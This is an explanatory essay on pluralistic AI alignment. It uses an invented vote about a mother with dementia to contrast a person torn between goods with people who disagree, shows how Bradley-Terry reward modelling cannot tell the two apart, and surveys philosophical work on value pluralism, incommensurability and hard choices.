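# Conflict within one person's values and disagreement between people in pluralistic AI alignment

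## One evenly split vote and two explanations for it

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the branch that aims for systems that serve or represent many values or perspectives instead of one average. It arose in reaction to the usual way of training language models on human feedback. In *Position*, a roadmap for the field, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that such training fits a model to the "average" human preference and treats variation among people as noise. They proposed that a model might instead present all the reasonable answers to a question (Overton pluralism), reflect a chosen perspective on request (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a chosen population does (distributional pluralism).

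The word "pluralism" has a longer history in philosophy, where it has two meanings. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, wrote about real goods that conflict within a single moral outlook. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, wrote about reasonable people who continue to disagree with one another. Sorensen and colleagues cite both men in the same parenthesis, as theorists who praised political pluralism. But a person torn between two goods differs from a public divided into two camps, even though the two can look identical in the data.

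Take a mother with early dementia who lives alone. In a care home she would be safer. In her own house she would be more independent. A hundred people hear the facts and have to say whether she should move, and fifty say that she should and fifty that she should stay. (Nobody ran this survey. It is an invented illustration, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.)

Two different populations could have produced that count. In the first, all hundred people are torn, because each cares about both the mother's safety and her independence, sees that they conflict here, and could have answered either way. This is within-person conflict, where two or more goods that one person accepts favour different options in the same choice. In the second population, fifty people are sure that she should move and fifty are sure that she should stay. This is between-person disagreement, where different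 people reach opposed judgments about what is good or right.

### How preference training works

Language models learn from answers like these. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has trained many such models, describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT.

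1. Developers start with a model that merely continues text, and train it on questions paired with good answers until it responds like an assistant.
2. People compare responses. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response.
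3. The language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the system close to where it started, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want and a system that chases it too hard goes wrong.

RLHF no longer dominates training as it did in 2023. Lambert describes it as one component among several, beside a newer method that rewards a model when a program can verify its answer, as in mathematics. No program can verify whether the mother should move, so developers still rely on human judgment for questions like hers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a critique of how the field interprets annotators' answers, that preference data remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Anthropic's *Public Summary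 of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material but does not describe how the company turns those data into a reward.

### From fifty votes each to a score difference of zero

Let y be a response that recommends the care home and y' a response that recommends staying in the house. The reward model gives them the scores r(y) and r(y'). To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

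P(y preferred to y') = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(y) - r(y'))))

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks y. The right side depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 2.2 about 90%.

Training runs the formula in the other direction. The choices are already there, and the task is to find the scores under which those choices would have been most probable. Write d for r(y) - r(y'). In the version of the calculation that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give, each vote for the care home adds log(1 + exp(-d)) to a running total, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible. Each vote for the house adds log(1 + exp(d)). For the hundred people the total is

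L(d) = 50 log(1 + exp(-d)) + 50 log(1 + exp(d))

The loss is about 81.3 at both d = 1 and d = -1. It is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 100 log 2, or about 69.3. In general, if a share p of people prefers y, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p, which happens at d = log(p / (1 - p)). When p is one half, this gives d = log 1 = 0.

p is the only fact about the hundred people that this calculation uses. It leaves out how sure each person was and whether the same person might have answered differently an hour later. Both populations have p = 0.5, so both give a difference of zero. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey also take only these pairwise shares as input.

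The difference in scores is exactly zero only if the reward model can assign any score to each response. Real reward models use the same parameters for many prompts, so what a model has learned from other questions about elderly parents may shift the difference slightly in one direction. The shift would be the same in both populations, though, so it does not help to tell them apart.

Under ideal conditions, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Developers choose β to set how strongly training favors high scores. The two responses have equal scores, so they get the same multiplier. If the system recommended the care home seven times for every three times it recommended the house before this stage, it will keep that ratio afterwards. The hundred votes didn't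 change the system's leaning between these two responses, which comes from its earlier training.

A slightly uneven vote has the opposite effect. If two people switch sides and the count becomes 52 to 48, the score difference is only 0.08, but with β at 50 the odds in favour of the care home grow about 55-fold. Halpern and colleagues warn about this magnification and report that many prominent projects keep only the majority answer to each comparison before training, which treats a 51 to 49 vote as unanimous. A hundred torn people could easily split 52 to 48 or 51 to 49 by chance.

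### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry model explains an even split in a way that fits neither population. A statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that the basic model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. On that assumption, people differ only because their answers are noisy, and a 50 to 50 split means the two responses are equally good. The torn people instead think each option has something important that the other lacks. The fifty people who are sure of the care home do not think the options are equally good either, and it would be strange to describe the other fifty as having misread a standard that all hundred share.

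In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person as having several priorities, and add up the evidence these give for each option separately. When both totals are high and close together, the person is in conflict. Their example is a runaway trolley that will hit either the person's mother or a thousand strangers. When both totals are low, the person is indifferent, as when the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Bradley-Terry and related models keep only the difference between the totals, which is close to zero in both cases, so they can't distinguish conflict from indifference. The care-home vote would therefore also fit a third population, a hundred people who don't care what happens to the mother in that case and answer at random.

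Asking ten thousand people once each, instead of a hundred, would not show which explanation is correct. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that when annotators' preferences differ, pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the distribution of those preferences.

Real annotators show signs of both conditions, though the evidence is rougher than in the invented case. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) analyses 5,475 ratings that 1,095 participants gave to 1,761 prompt-response pairs. Raters of the same pair differed in 85.3% of cases, but this overstates how often they held opposing views, because a one-point gap on a five-point scale counts as disagreement. Participants also gave mixed verdicts on single responses. Of the responses rated emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic and 33.5% were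 also rated stereotypically biased. Seeing both a merit and a fault in one response can lead to being torn between two options, though it does not itself amount to that conflict.

People who answer the same question twice are closer to the first population. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one annotator had scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers think that such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, and that the score depends on which of these the annotator has in mind. They classify 14 of the 44 cases this way. In another 25, they think the annotator had no opinion to begin with, like the person who scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you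 today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Because they selected all 44 cases for their inconsistent scores, the cases don't show how common wavering is. They do show that some annotators could have answered either way, and they give a reason not to assume that everyone who wavers is weighing two goods.

### One problem or two

Are the two populations one problem for an AI system, or two?

There is a case for treating both populations the same way. Their data and score are the same, and a response that presents the case for both the care home and the house seems like a decent answer for anyone in either population. A developer might reasonably conclude that the solution is to stop averaging, and that it doesn't much matter whether the variety was within each person or between people.

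The two populations, however, break different assumptions. Ghafouri and colleagues list three that the standard method depends on: each person has a preference about a response, the annotation task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. The first population breaks the first assumption, because a person who could have answered either way may have no settled preference to capture. Combining the answers more carefully would not fix this. The second population breaks the third assumption, because the two groups of fifty are not giving noisy versions of a single signal.

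Pluralistic alignment has concentrated on the last assumption. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, describes the field as treating human disagreement as part of the target of alignment, and classes fitting a system to one individual as a neighbouring question. The second population therefore belongs in the field, but it is harder to say where the first belongs. The survey describes personalisation as a matter of whether a response suits a particular individual. If the way to find out is to predict which answer that individual prefers, there is nothing definite to predict for a torn person.

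Flanigan and Si conclude that there are two problems. Across individuals, they write, the central difficulty is to define an external rule that makes trade-offs fairly, while within an individual it is to learn how that person wants to reconcile them. This contrast looks plausible in the care-home case. If a system recommends the care home to everyone in the second population, fifty people get advice they firmly reject, and they can ask why the other fifty had their way. In the first population, each of the hundred gives up the same thing by following that recommendation, some of her mother's independence, and no losing side can complain of unfairness. A torn daughter could instead complain that the system settled a question she was still thinking through.

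But Flanigan and Si state the contrast more than they argue for it, and their model covers only a single person. The two populations are separate problems only if some way of treating people is right for the hundred torn people and wrong for the two opposing groups of fifty, or the reverse, even though the recorded votes are the same. A difference in how the people in each population feel would not be enough.

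## Berlin on conflict among goods within one outlook

The hundred torn people each care about the mother's safety and about her independence. Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford, argued that collisions of this kind are a permanent part of human life. He returned to the argument thirty years later in "The Pursuit of the Ideal", an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988. Neither text proceeds step by step, and the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page on *Two Concepts of Liberty* acknowledges that readers have found parts of the lecture ambiguous or inconsistent. Four separate claims can be drawn out of the two texts:

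1. There are several ultimate goods, which people pursue for their own sake and not as a means to something else. Berlin's examples include liberty, equality, justice and mercy.
2. People cannot realise all of these goods together.
3. No common scale ranks the goods in every case.
4. Some choices therefore involve a real loss, even when the person chooses well.

The first claim is value pluralism, the view that there are several basic goods that don't reduce to one. Its opposite is value monism, the view that all goods reduce to one basic good or are measured by it. Someone could accept value pluralism and deny the other claims by holding that friendship and knowledge are distinct goods that never conflict. Conflict does not prove pluralism either, because someone who thinks that only pleasure matters must still choose which of two friends gets a single concert ticket.

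The claim about scales is more modest than it may sound. Berlin objected to the idea that moral decision is an operation which "a slide rule could, in principle, perform", and he held that not all human goals are commensurable, meaning that some of them share no unit of measurement. But he also recommended trade-offs. In a concrete situation, he thought, some claims weigh more than others and people have to set priorities, though never final ones. A daughter can have good reason to put safety first this winter without believing that safety always beats independence. (Whether two options can be compared at all when their values share no unit is a further question.)

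Berlin gave two arguments that goods conflict. In 1958 he argued mainly from experience. Nobody has a guarantee that all good things are compatible, so people have to rely on what they observe, and they observe conflicts. In 1988 he called the incompatibility of some great goods a conceptual truth. He argued that if someone promises a perfect world in which justice and mercy never conflict, the words no longer mean what they mean to us. This conceptual argument works well for justice and mercy, because mercy consists partly in sparing people a punishment that strict justice demands. It is less convincing for the care home, since the mother's safety and independence conflict because she has dementia and lives alone, and a live-in carer or a better drug might end the conflict. The argument from experience is enough for her case, because her daughter still has to choose between the two now,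 even if better circumstances would end the conflict.

None of the four claims refers to a second person. Berlin wrote that conflict could never be wholly eliminated from human life, "either personal or social". Some of his examples involve two parties, as when he warns that total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs. But a legislator who cares about the liberty of both the strong and the weak faces that conflict within her own values, even though her choice affects many people.

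### Sartre's student

Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) described a pupil who came to him for advice during the war. The young man wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940, by joining the Free French forces in England. His parents had quarrelled, and his father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. His mother lived for her remaining son and would fall into despair if he left or died.

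Sartre saw the student as hesitating between two kinds of morality, one of devotion to a particular person and one with a wider scope but more debatable validity. Christian doctrine required him to love his neighbour but didn't settle whether he owed more to his mother or to his fellow patriots. Kant's ethics forbade him to treat people merely as a means, but he risked treating the soldiers who fought for him that way if he stayed, and his mother that way if he went.

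Part of his trouble was that he did not know what would happen if he left. Staying would certainly help his mother, but he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way to England or spend the war filling in forms. Even if he had known he would arrive safely and fight usefully, his mother would still have despaired, and he would still have had a reason to stay. More information would have made the choice clearer without removing the conflict.

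Conflict between goods differs from indecision. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a shopper who takes one tin of soup from a row of identical tins. The shopper might hesitate for some time, but she loses nothing whichever tin she takes. Conflict between goods, unlike indecision, can also remain after a person decides. The student could have left for England without hesitation and still accepted that his mother had a claim on him. So some of the fifty people who are sure that the mother with dementia should move may still be conflicted, because they may care about her independence as much as the torn people do.

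Sartre drew a conclusion from the case that Berlin could not accept. He told the student, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent", and elsewhere in the same text he held that an option has value only because someone chooses it. On that view, once the student had left, staying would have had no value and he would have given up nothing. Berlin maintained that there are objective values, so the student would be facing two claims that he did not make up. The story fits Berlin's view better than Sartre's, because even in Sartre's telling the mother's need matters before her son has chosen anything.

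### What the student would still owe

The English philosopher Bernard Williams based an argument on what remains after such a choice. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), he compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires.

Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. A traveller who believes that her train leaves at ten drops that belief once she accepts a timetable that lists it at nine, and she has nothing to make up for. Someone who wants both to stay at a party and to sleep may go home and still wish that he had stayed. Similarly, even if the student is right to join the Free French, he does not discover that his mother's claim on him was mistaken. He still has reason to write to her, to ask a relative to look in on her and to regret what his leaving has done. If he had found out that she was glad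 to see him go, he would owe her much less, because he would have been wrong about what she needed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* report a related argument from another of his papers, that to be rational, people must regard conflicts among their beliefs as something they can eliminate, but need not regard ethical conflicts that way. Berlin made a similar point when he wrote that if values clash within one individual, it does not follow that some are true and others false. Williams knew of the connection and opened *Conflicts of Values* (1979) with Berlin's insistence that values are plural, can conflict and do not reduce to one another.

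Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, starts from the distinction between outweighing a claim and cancelling it. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch. If the friend calls it off, she cancels the promise and he owes her nothing. If he misses lunch because he is driving an injured stranger to hospital, the stranger's need outweighs the promise, but he still owes his friend an explanation and perhaps another lunch. The student's mother, like the friend in the second case, has a claim that is outweighed but not cancelled.

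Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why a person should feel regret at not acting on a defeated reason. This seems right, since people feel guilty even about accidents they could not have prevented, so the feeling alone proves little. The missing step may be that the mother has lost something she could fairly expect from her son, even if he had a better reason to leave. If so, the argument is stronger for obligations than for goods in general, because someone who chose medicine over music may miss music for the rest of her life without owing anyone anything.

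The care-home decision is closer to the student's case. A daughter who moves her mother into a care home for safety still has a reason to protect her mother's remaining independence, by letting her keep her own furniture or decide how to spend the day. The daughter would have no such reason if choosing the care home had shown that independence didn't matter.

### How monists explain the same choices

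Williams's comparison shows at most that a claim can still have force after being overridden. Concluding that there are several basic goods requires another premise, which the philosopher Michael Stocker supplied. He argued that if there were only one good, the better option would lack nothing that the worse one could have provided. For example, it makes no sense to regret taking a hundred euros instead of fifty. So if it is rational to regret giving up an option one was right to reject, that option must have offered a different kind of good.

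Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher, replied for the monists with an example that Mason describes. A person can give five units of pleasure to A or ten units to B. Giving ten to B is better, but the person can reasonably regret that A gets none, even though pleasure is the only good at stake. One basic good can also come in different forms. If one option would produce value through knowledge and the other through enjoyment, someone who chooses the knowledge misses the enjoyment. In the same way, a monist can say that the student's mother and the people of occupied France would enjoy the same good, happiness, and that the student can still grieve over the share his mother would lose.

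Pluralists answer that this is the wrong kind of regret. If only the total matters morally, B's ten units replace A's five and add five more, so there is no moral loss to regret. The student may feel sorry for his mother, but the theory gives him no reason to think he owes her anything. Mason thinks the two sides are at an impasse. Hurka can explain people's regrets without calling them irrational, but he can't show that they are regrets for a moral loss.

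Monists can still explain the student's regret. As Mason points out, a monist can hold that only one thing ultimately matters and still advise people not to decide by calculating it, since those who constantly aim at the best total often miss it. A son who feels indebted to the mother he left will probably treat people better over a lifetime than one who thinks he owes her nothing more, so the monist can regard his sense of debt as a useful habit. This explanation is coherent, and regret by itself can't rule it out. But it requires the monist to reinterpret what the student feels, which the pluralist can take at face value.

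Another monist reply is that people do choose between goods, and their choices would reveal a common scale. Suppose a daughter would accept a 5% yearly risk of a serious fall to keep her mother at home, but not a 30% risk. The point between them at which she changes her mind shows how much safety she will give up for independence. Enough of these points would reveal a scale, even if she believes the goods share no unit. A good's value on that scale can depend on how much of it a person already has. A tenth doughnut adds less pleasure than the first, and the same amount of independence may matter more to a person when she has little left than when she had plenty. Monists can therefore explain why trade-offs shift from case to case without bringing in a second basic good.

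James Griffin, a philosopher of well-being, accepted the scale but denied that it measures a single good. He held that people first rank things by what they are like, and that the quantities are derived from this ranking. He called the resulting measure worth to one's life. Mason doubts that this is still pluralism, because worth to one's life looks very much like one supreme value. Williams would have questioned the monist's assumption that two considerations can be weighed only if a third underlies both. A town council can weigh the beauty of an old bridge against the cost of repairing it without treating beauty as a kind of money or finding something that both are instances of.

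Raz objected to an earlier step in the reply, the assumption that a choice reveals a ranking. He thought that reasons often leave several options eligible, and the person then just chooses one. The daughter's switching point would then show only what she chose. Mason finds this plausible for a choice between a banana and a pear. It is less satisfying for a moral decision, because choosing without a further reason looks much like arbitrarily picking one side.

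Sartre's student proposed to stay with his mother if he loved her enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre pointed out that only staying would establish that he loved her that much, so he couldn't use the strength of his feeling to decide. Similarly, a scale of values inferred from past choices may predict the next choice quite well, but it can't show that the choice would be right.

Berlin's claim about scales is the most open to challenge of his four. Someone who makes consistent trade-offs across many different decisions has something that works like a scale, even if it isn't based on any single good. His claim about loss can still hold, because the higher-ranked option may lack what the other one offered.

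A person's values can conflict even if monism is true. Mason separates the view that there are several basic values from the weaker view that several goods matter in everyday choices, where all of them may contribute to one basic value. Almost everyone accepts the weaker view. A daughter who believes that only happiness matters in the end can still be torn between safety and independence, because each would make her mother happy in a different way. An AI developer can recognise that she is torn without settling the dispute between monists and pluralists. The dispute matters more after she decides, when the pluralist can say that something is still owed and the monist has to explain why it seems so.

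### From one person to whole cultures

Berlin came to his view by reading about differences between moralities and societies, not by thinking about torn individuals. In his 1988 address, he recalled that Machiavelli first shook his belief that all true ends are compatible. Machiavelli observed that a state like republican Rome needs proud and forceful citizens, and that people who practise Christian humility will be no match for ruthless rivals. He offered no higher standard for deciding between the two moralities. Berlin then read the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who thought each society has its own vision of the world. In Vico's account, the Homeric Greeks were cruel and oppressive, but they created the *Iliad*, which a gentler age could not do. The eighteenth-century German thinker Johann Gottfried Herder compared nations in a similar way and thought each had its own "center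 of gravity".

The historian Arnaldo Momigliano took Vico and Herder for relativists, but Berlin thought his friend was mistaken. Relativism, as Berlin described it, treats values like a taste for coffee or champagne, about which there is nothing more to say. A pluralist believes that people can use imagination to understand why a distant society pursued its ends, and can also criticise those ends. Berlin thought there were limits to what can count as a human end. If people worshipped trees only because they are made of wood, and could give no other reason, he said he would not know what they meant. He also allowed no compromise on slavery, ritual murder or torture for pleasure.

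Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, a reference article on political thought, distinguishes relativists from pluralists by what each calls incommensurable. Relativists apply the term to whole cultures, which they think nobody can compare, so a person who adopts one culture over another loses nothing that anyone could identify. Pluralists apply it to values, wherever they occur, and think that choosing between them does bring a loss. Berlin's own wording fits this distinction less neatly, since he describes Vico's societies as having values and ways of creating that are incommensurable with one another. He still differs from the relativist there because he believes in a common humanity, which lets people understand cultures they would never want to join.

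Berlin's account covers more than conflict within one person. In the address he lists clashes between cultures, between groups in the same culture, "between you and me" and inside a single individual. Three of his four claims apply to cultures fairly easily. Homeric heroism and modern compassion are different ends, a society that fully pursued one would have to give up much of the other, and Racine is not an advance on Sophocles. The claim about loss applies only in part. A world that can no longer produce an *Iliad* has lost something, but nobody decided to give it up and nobody owes the Greeks amends. Williams's argument depends on one agent who recognises two competing claims and acts on one of them, and a civilisation is not that kind of agent.

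Understanding a value is also different from accepting it. Berlin could admire what the Greeks lived for without wishing to live that way himself. A reader who understands Homeric honour is not torn between honour and pity unless she also values honour to some degree. Two people can also have different goals without making opposed judgments. One may devote her life to painting and the other to nursing, and each may think the other chose well. In Berlin's example of a clash between two people, one believes in always telling the truth, while the other thinks the truth is sometimes too painful and destructive. These two would give opposed answers about the same case, but it takes more argument to show that the plurality of goods explains why.

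A clash between cultures can also become a conflict within one person. Suppose a woman grew up believing that children should look after their old parents at home, then moved abroad and came to believe just as firmly that adults should be free to live their own lives. When her mother develops dementia, she still holds both beliefs, and they favour different choices. If her brother holds only the first belief and her husband only the second, the two men disagree with each other, and she can see what each of them would be giving up.

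## When neither option is better and they are not equal

Berlin's claim that some goods share no unit of measurement does not imply that nobody can rank the options in which those goods conflict. The word "incommensurable" goes back to Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans discovered that no length, however short, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. They could still see that the diagonal is longer, as Andersson and Herlitz point out in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), a collection of essays they edited.

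People can often rank options just as easily when the values at stake have no common unit. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2016), the philosopher Ruth Chang compares achieving a lifetime goal with enjoying a gourmet meal. The achievement does far more for a person's life, but it is hard to believe it does exactly 6.4 times as much. Or suppose the mother with dementia has fallen downstairs twice this month. A care home would remove almost all of the danger, and the only independence she would lose there is choosing when to eat breakfast. Her daughter doesn't need an exchange rate between safety and independence to see that the home is better.

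Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang notes in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* (2015) that incomparable options can't share a unit, because one would then have more units than the other, fewer, or the same number. But options without a shared unit can still be comparable, as the breakfast example shows. Raz and several others call incomparable options "incommensurable", which has helped to blur the distinction between lacking a shared unit and being incomparable. Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly, for options that stand in no relation of comparison at all, because she thinks options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal.

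### The small-improvement test

A daughter who ranks neither the care home nor her mother's house above the other may think they are equally good. Raz proposed testing this by improving one option slightly and seeing whether it is now better than the other. The comparison needs a fixed standard, because an option can only be better in some particular respect. Here the standard is how well the mother's life would go overall, including both her safety and her independence.

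Suppose the daughter has visited the home, thought hard and ranked neither option above the other. The home then offers her mother a garden room at the same price, with a door onto a lawn where she can potter about without asking anyone. This makes the home better than it was. The daughter thinks again and still doesn't rank it above staying. If her judgments are correct, four premises hold:

1. The home is not better than staying, and staying is not better than the home.
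2. The home with the garden room is better than the home without it.
3. The home with the garden room is not better than staying.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is also better than the other.

Suppose the plain home and staying were equally good. Then, by premises 2 and 4, the home with the garden room would be better than staying, which contradicts premise 3. So the plain home and staying are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better than the other.

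Premise 4 is a form of transitivity. It works for planks, where a plank longer than one of two equal planks is longer than both, and it works for options that are equal. If the home had two identical rooms free and put a bookcase the mother would like in one of them, the daughter would know which to take. "Neither is better" isn't transitive in this way. It is true of the plain home and staying, and of staying and the garden room, but the garden room is better than the plain home.

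The improvement has to matter by the standard used to compare the options. A shopping voucher for the daughter wouldn't count, because she could ignore it and still believe the options were equally good for her mother. The test leaves open whether a larger improvement would be enough. If the home offered a private flat with its own front door, the daughter might well rank moving there above staying.

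### Why one utility function cannot represent her

Standard models of rational choice assume that preferences are transitive and complete, as Goodman (2021) explains in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness means that, for any two options, a person either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. If both assumptions hold, a utility function u can assign a real number to each option in a finite list, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options the person is indifferent between.

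The daughter's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function u can represent them. If one did, u(home) would have to be greater than, less than or equal to u(staying). Either of the first two would give her a preference between home and staying that she doesn't have. If the utilities were equal, u(garden room), which is greater than u(home), would also be greater than u(staying), but she doesn't prefer the garden room to staying. Less precise utilities wouldn't help, because even ranking the options first, second and third would put staying in a position that doesn't match her preferences.

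A single function can still be consistent with every preference she has. Scoring the plain home 5, staying 5.5 and the garden room 6 correctly ranks the garden room above the plain home. But these scores also rank staying above the plain home and the garden room above staying, and she has neither preference. Goodman argues that this is why an AI system that optimises a single score misses such cases.

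Incompleteness also affects the monist's argument that the daughter reveals a common scale when she changes her mind somewhere between a 5% and a 30% yearly risk of a serious fall. If her preferences were complete and changed smoothly with the risk, she would be indifferent at one level of risk. If they are incomplete, there may instead be a range, perhaps from 12% to 20%, in which she ranks neither option higher, even after a handrail cuts the risk from 18% to 16%. Her choices within that range would not reveal a scale.

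The standard alternative represents her with a set of utility functions. One option counts as better than another only if it has a higher value under every function in the set. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that the plain home gets 8 for safety and 3 for independence, while staying gets 3 for safety and 8 for independence. The garden room raises the home's independence score to 4. Of the two functions in her set, one weights safety at 0.4 and independence at 0.6, and the other reverses the weights.

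| Option | Safety weight 0.4 | Safety weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Plain home | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Home with garden room | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Both functions rank the garden room above the plain home, so the garden room is better. They disagree about whether staying ranks above or below each of these options, so staying is neither better nor worse than either. A private flat that raised the home's independence score to 6 would score 6.8 and 7.2, which is higher than staying on both functions. Adding all the weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would not change these results. Each function has its own exchange rate between the two goods, and nothing in the set singles out one rate as correct.

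A person with incomplete preferences also needs a different rule for choosing, because there may be no option at least as good as all the others. Andersson and Herlitz describe a rule from the economist Amartya Sen, which permits any option unless an available alternative is better. If all three options are open, the daughter may choose to stay or to take the garden room, but not the plain home.

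The mathematics does not determine what the functions represent. They might be her guesses about a true ranking, different ways of making "better" precise, or rankings a reasonable person could adopt.

### Not knowing which option is better

The simplest explanation is that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the daughter doesn't know which. This explains the test result very well. Someone who lifts two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier will probably still be unable to tell after adding a pair of socks to one of them, even though both suitcases have definite weights. The daughter's task is much harder, because she has to predict how the dementia will progress and whether her mother will make friends in the home, and then judge how much each matters. On this view, she has concluded that the home is not better only because she can't see that it is, so premises 1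 and 3 are unsupported and at least one of them is false.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) replies with cases in which ignorance is unlikely. A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and decides that neither tastes better to her at that moment. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. She has more authority than anyone else over how things taste to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. Chang makes the same argument about a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

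The dessert case gives good reason to doubt that ignorance explains every hard choice. It is weaker evidence about the care-home case, because the daughter has no comparable authority over how well her mother's life would go. Chang also argues that people need only be certain enough that neither option is better to act on it, even if they don't know it, as someone on her way to work can be certain enough that she turned off the kitchen lights. But Chang accepts that higher stakes require more confidence, and the daughter's stakes are high.

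If the choice is hard because the daughter doesn't know enough, she should find out more. She could ask for a trial fortnight in the home, get a better estimate of the risk of falls and ask her mother on a good day what she fears most. She should stop when learning more is unlikely to improve the decision enough to justify the time and effort, and then act on her best estimate of which option is better. Some of this is worth doing whichever explanation is right, since she can't tell in advance whether the choice would still be hard once she knew more.

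### Borderline cases of "better"

The moral philosopher John Broome thinks the difficulty can remain even when all the facts are known, because "better" is vague. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), he compares it with "redder". Take a reddish orange and a row of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those at the purple end are definitely not, and some in between are borderline. Broome arranges the options of Sartre's student in the same way, with versions of leaving for England that range from an easy passage to one that will probably fail. The first is definitely better than staying with his mother, and the last is definitely worse. For versions in the middle, it is indeterminate whether leaving or staying is better.

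Broome analyses vagueness by considering all the admissible ways of making a word precise. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Each function in the set of utility functions can then naturally be read as one way of making "better" precise. Premises 1 and 3 of the test are then not definitely true. On each precise version, either one of the daughter's options is better or they are equal, but the result differs between versions.

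The account doesn't need a new kind of relation, because everyone already accepts that "better" has borderline cases. It also fits the impression that gradually improving the home brings it gradually closer to being better than staying. Broome argues that if there were a zone in which the home was definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to staying, every home in that zone would have the same standing relative to staying, even though some were better than others.

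His main argument concerns choices made in sequence. On Monday the daughter turns down the garden room and keeps her mother at home. By Friday another family has taken the garden room, and she accepts the plain home. She doesn't seem to choose a worse option over a better one on either day, but her mother ends up in the plain home when she could have had the garden room. (Broome's example is Sartre's student, who refuses a fairly safe passage to Britain one day and accepts a riskier one the next.) In the table, Friday's choice is wrong if safety has a weight of 0.4, because staying scores 6.0 and the plain home 5.0. Monday's is wrong if the weight is 0.6, because the garden room scores 6.4 and staying 5.0. So the daughter definitely made a wrong choice, though there may be no answer as to which. Broome thinks this is the right verdict, and that it is hard to explain if both choices are definitely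 permissible, as some accounts hold.

He no longer relies fully on an earlier argument that used what he called the collapsing principle. The principle says that if staying is definitely not better than the home, but the home is not definitely not better than staying, then the home is definitely better. Luke Elson, a philosopher at the University of Reading, found a counterexample in his own holiday plans. He prefers large countries to others, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. The principle makes France definitely better than Ireland, which would require France to be definitely large, and China definitely better than France, which would require France to be definitely not large. Elson still thinks that such cases are vague, and he defends this view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*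 (2017).

In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang objects that people can settle a borderline case by stipulation. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, someone can decide to count him as bald, and no question remains about whether he is. The daughter can't settle her question by deciding to use "better" in a way that favours safety. Some defenders of vagueness attribute the remaining difficulty to anxiety about high stakes, but Chang finds the same difficulty when a teacher compares the beauty of two very different finger paintings. The objection has force, although a defender could answer that what "better" covers matters far more than what "bald" covers, because people act on their judgments of what is better.

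If Broome is right, the daughter may have to pick without a reason that settles the matter. Her position still differs from that of a shopper choosing between identical tins of soup, because it may be that neither option is definitely permissible. The better the home on offer, the more permissible it is to choose it. Monday's choice does not oblige her to refuse the plain home on Friday, since she may have come to regret that choice and be willing to give something up to reverse it.

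### Choosing without a ranking

Raz accepts the test's result that neither option is better and they are not equal, and he thinks there is no further comparison to discover. If safety and independence are different goods, it is hard to see what would guarantee a ranking of every pair of options that combine them. Andersson and Herlitz think the burden of proof lies with those who say such a ranking always exists.

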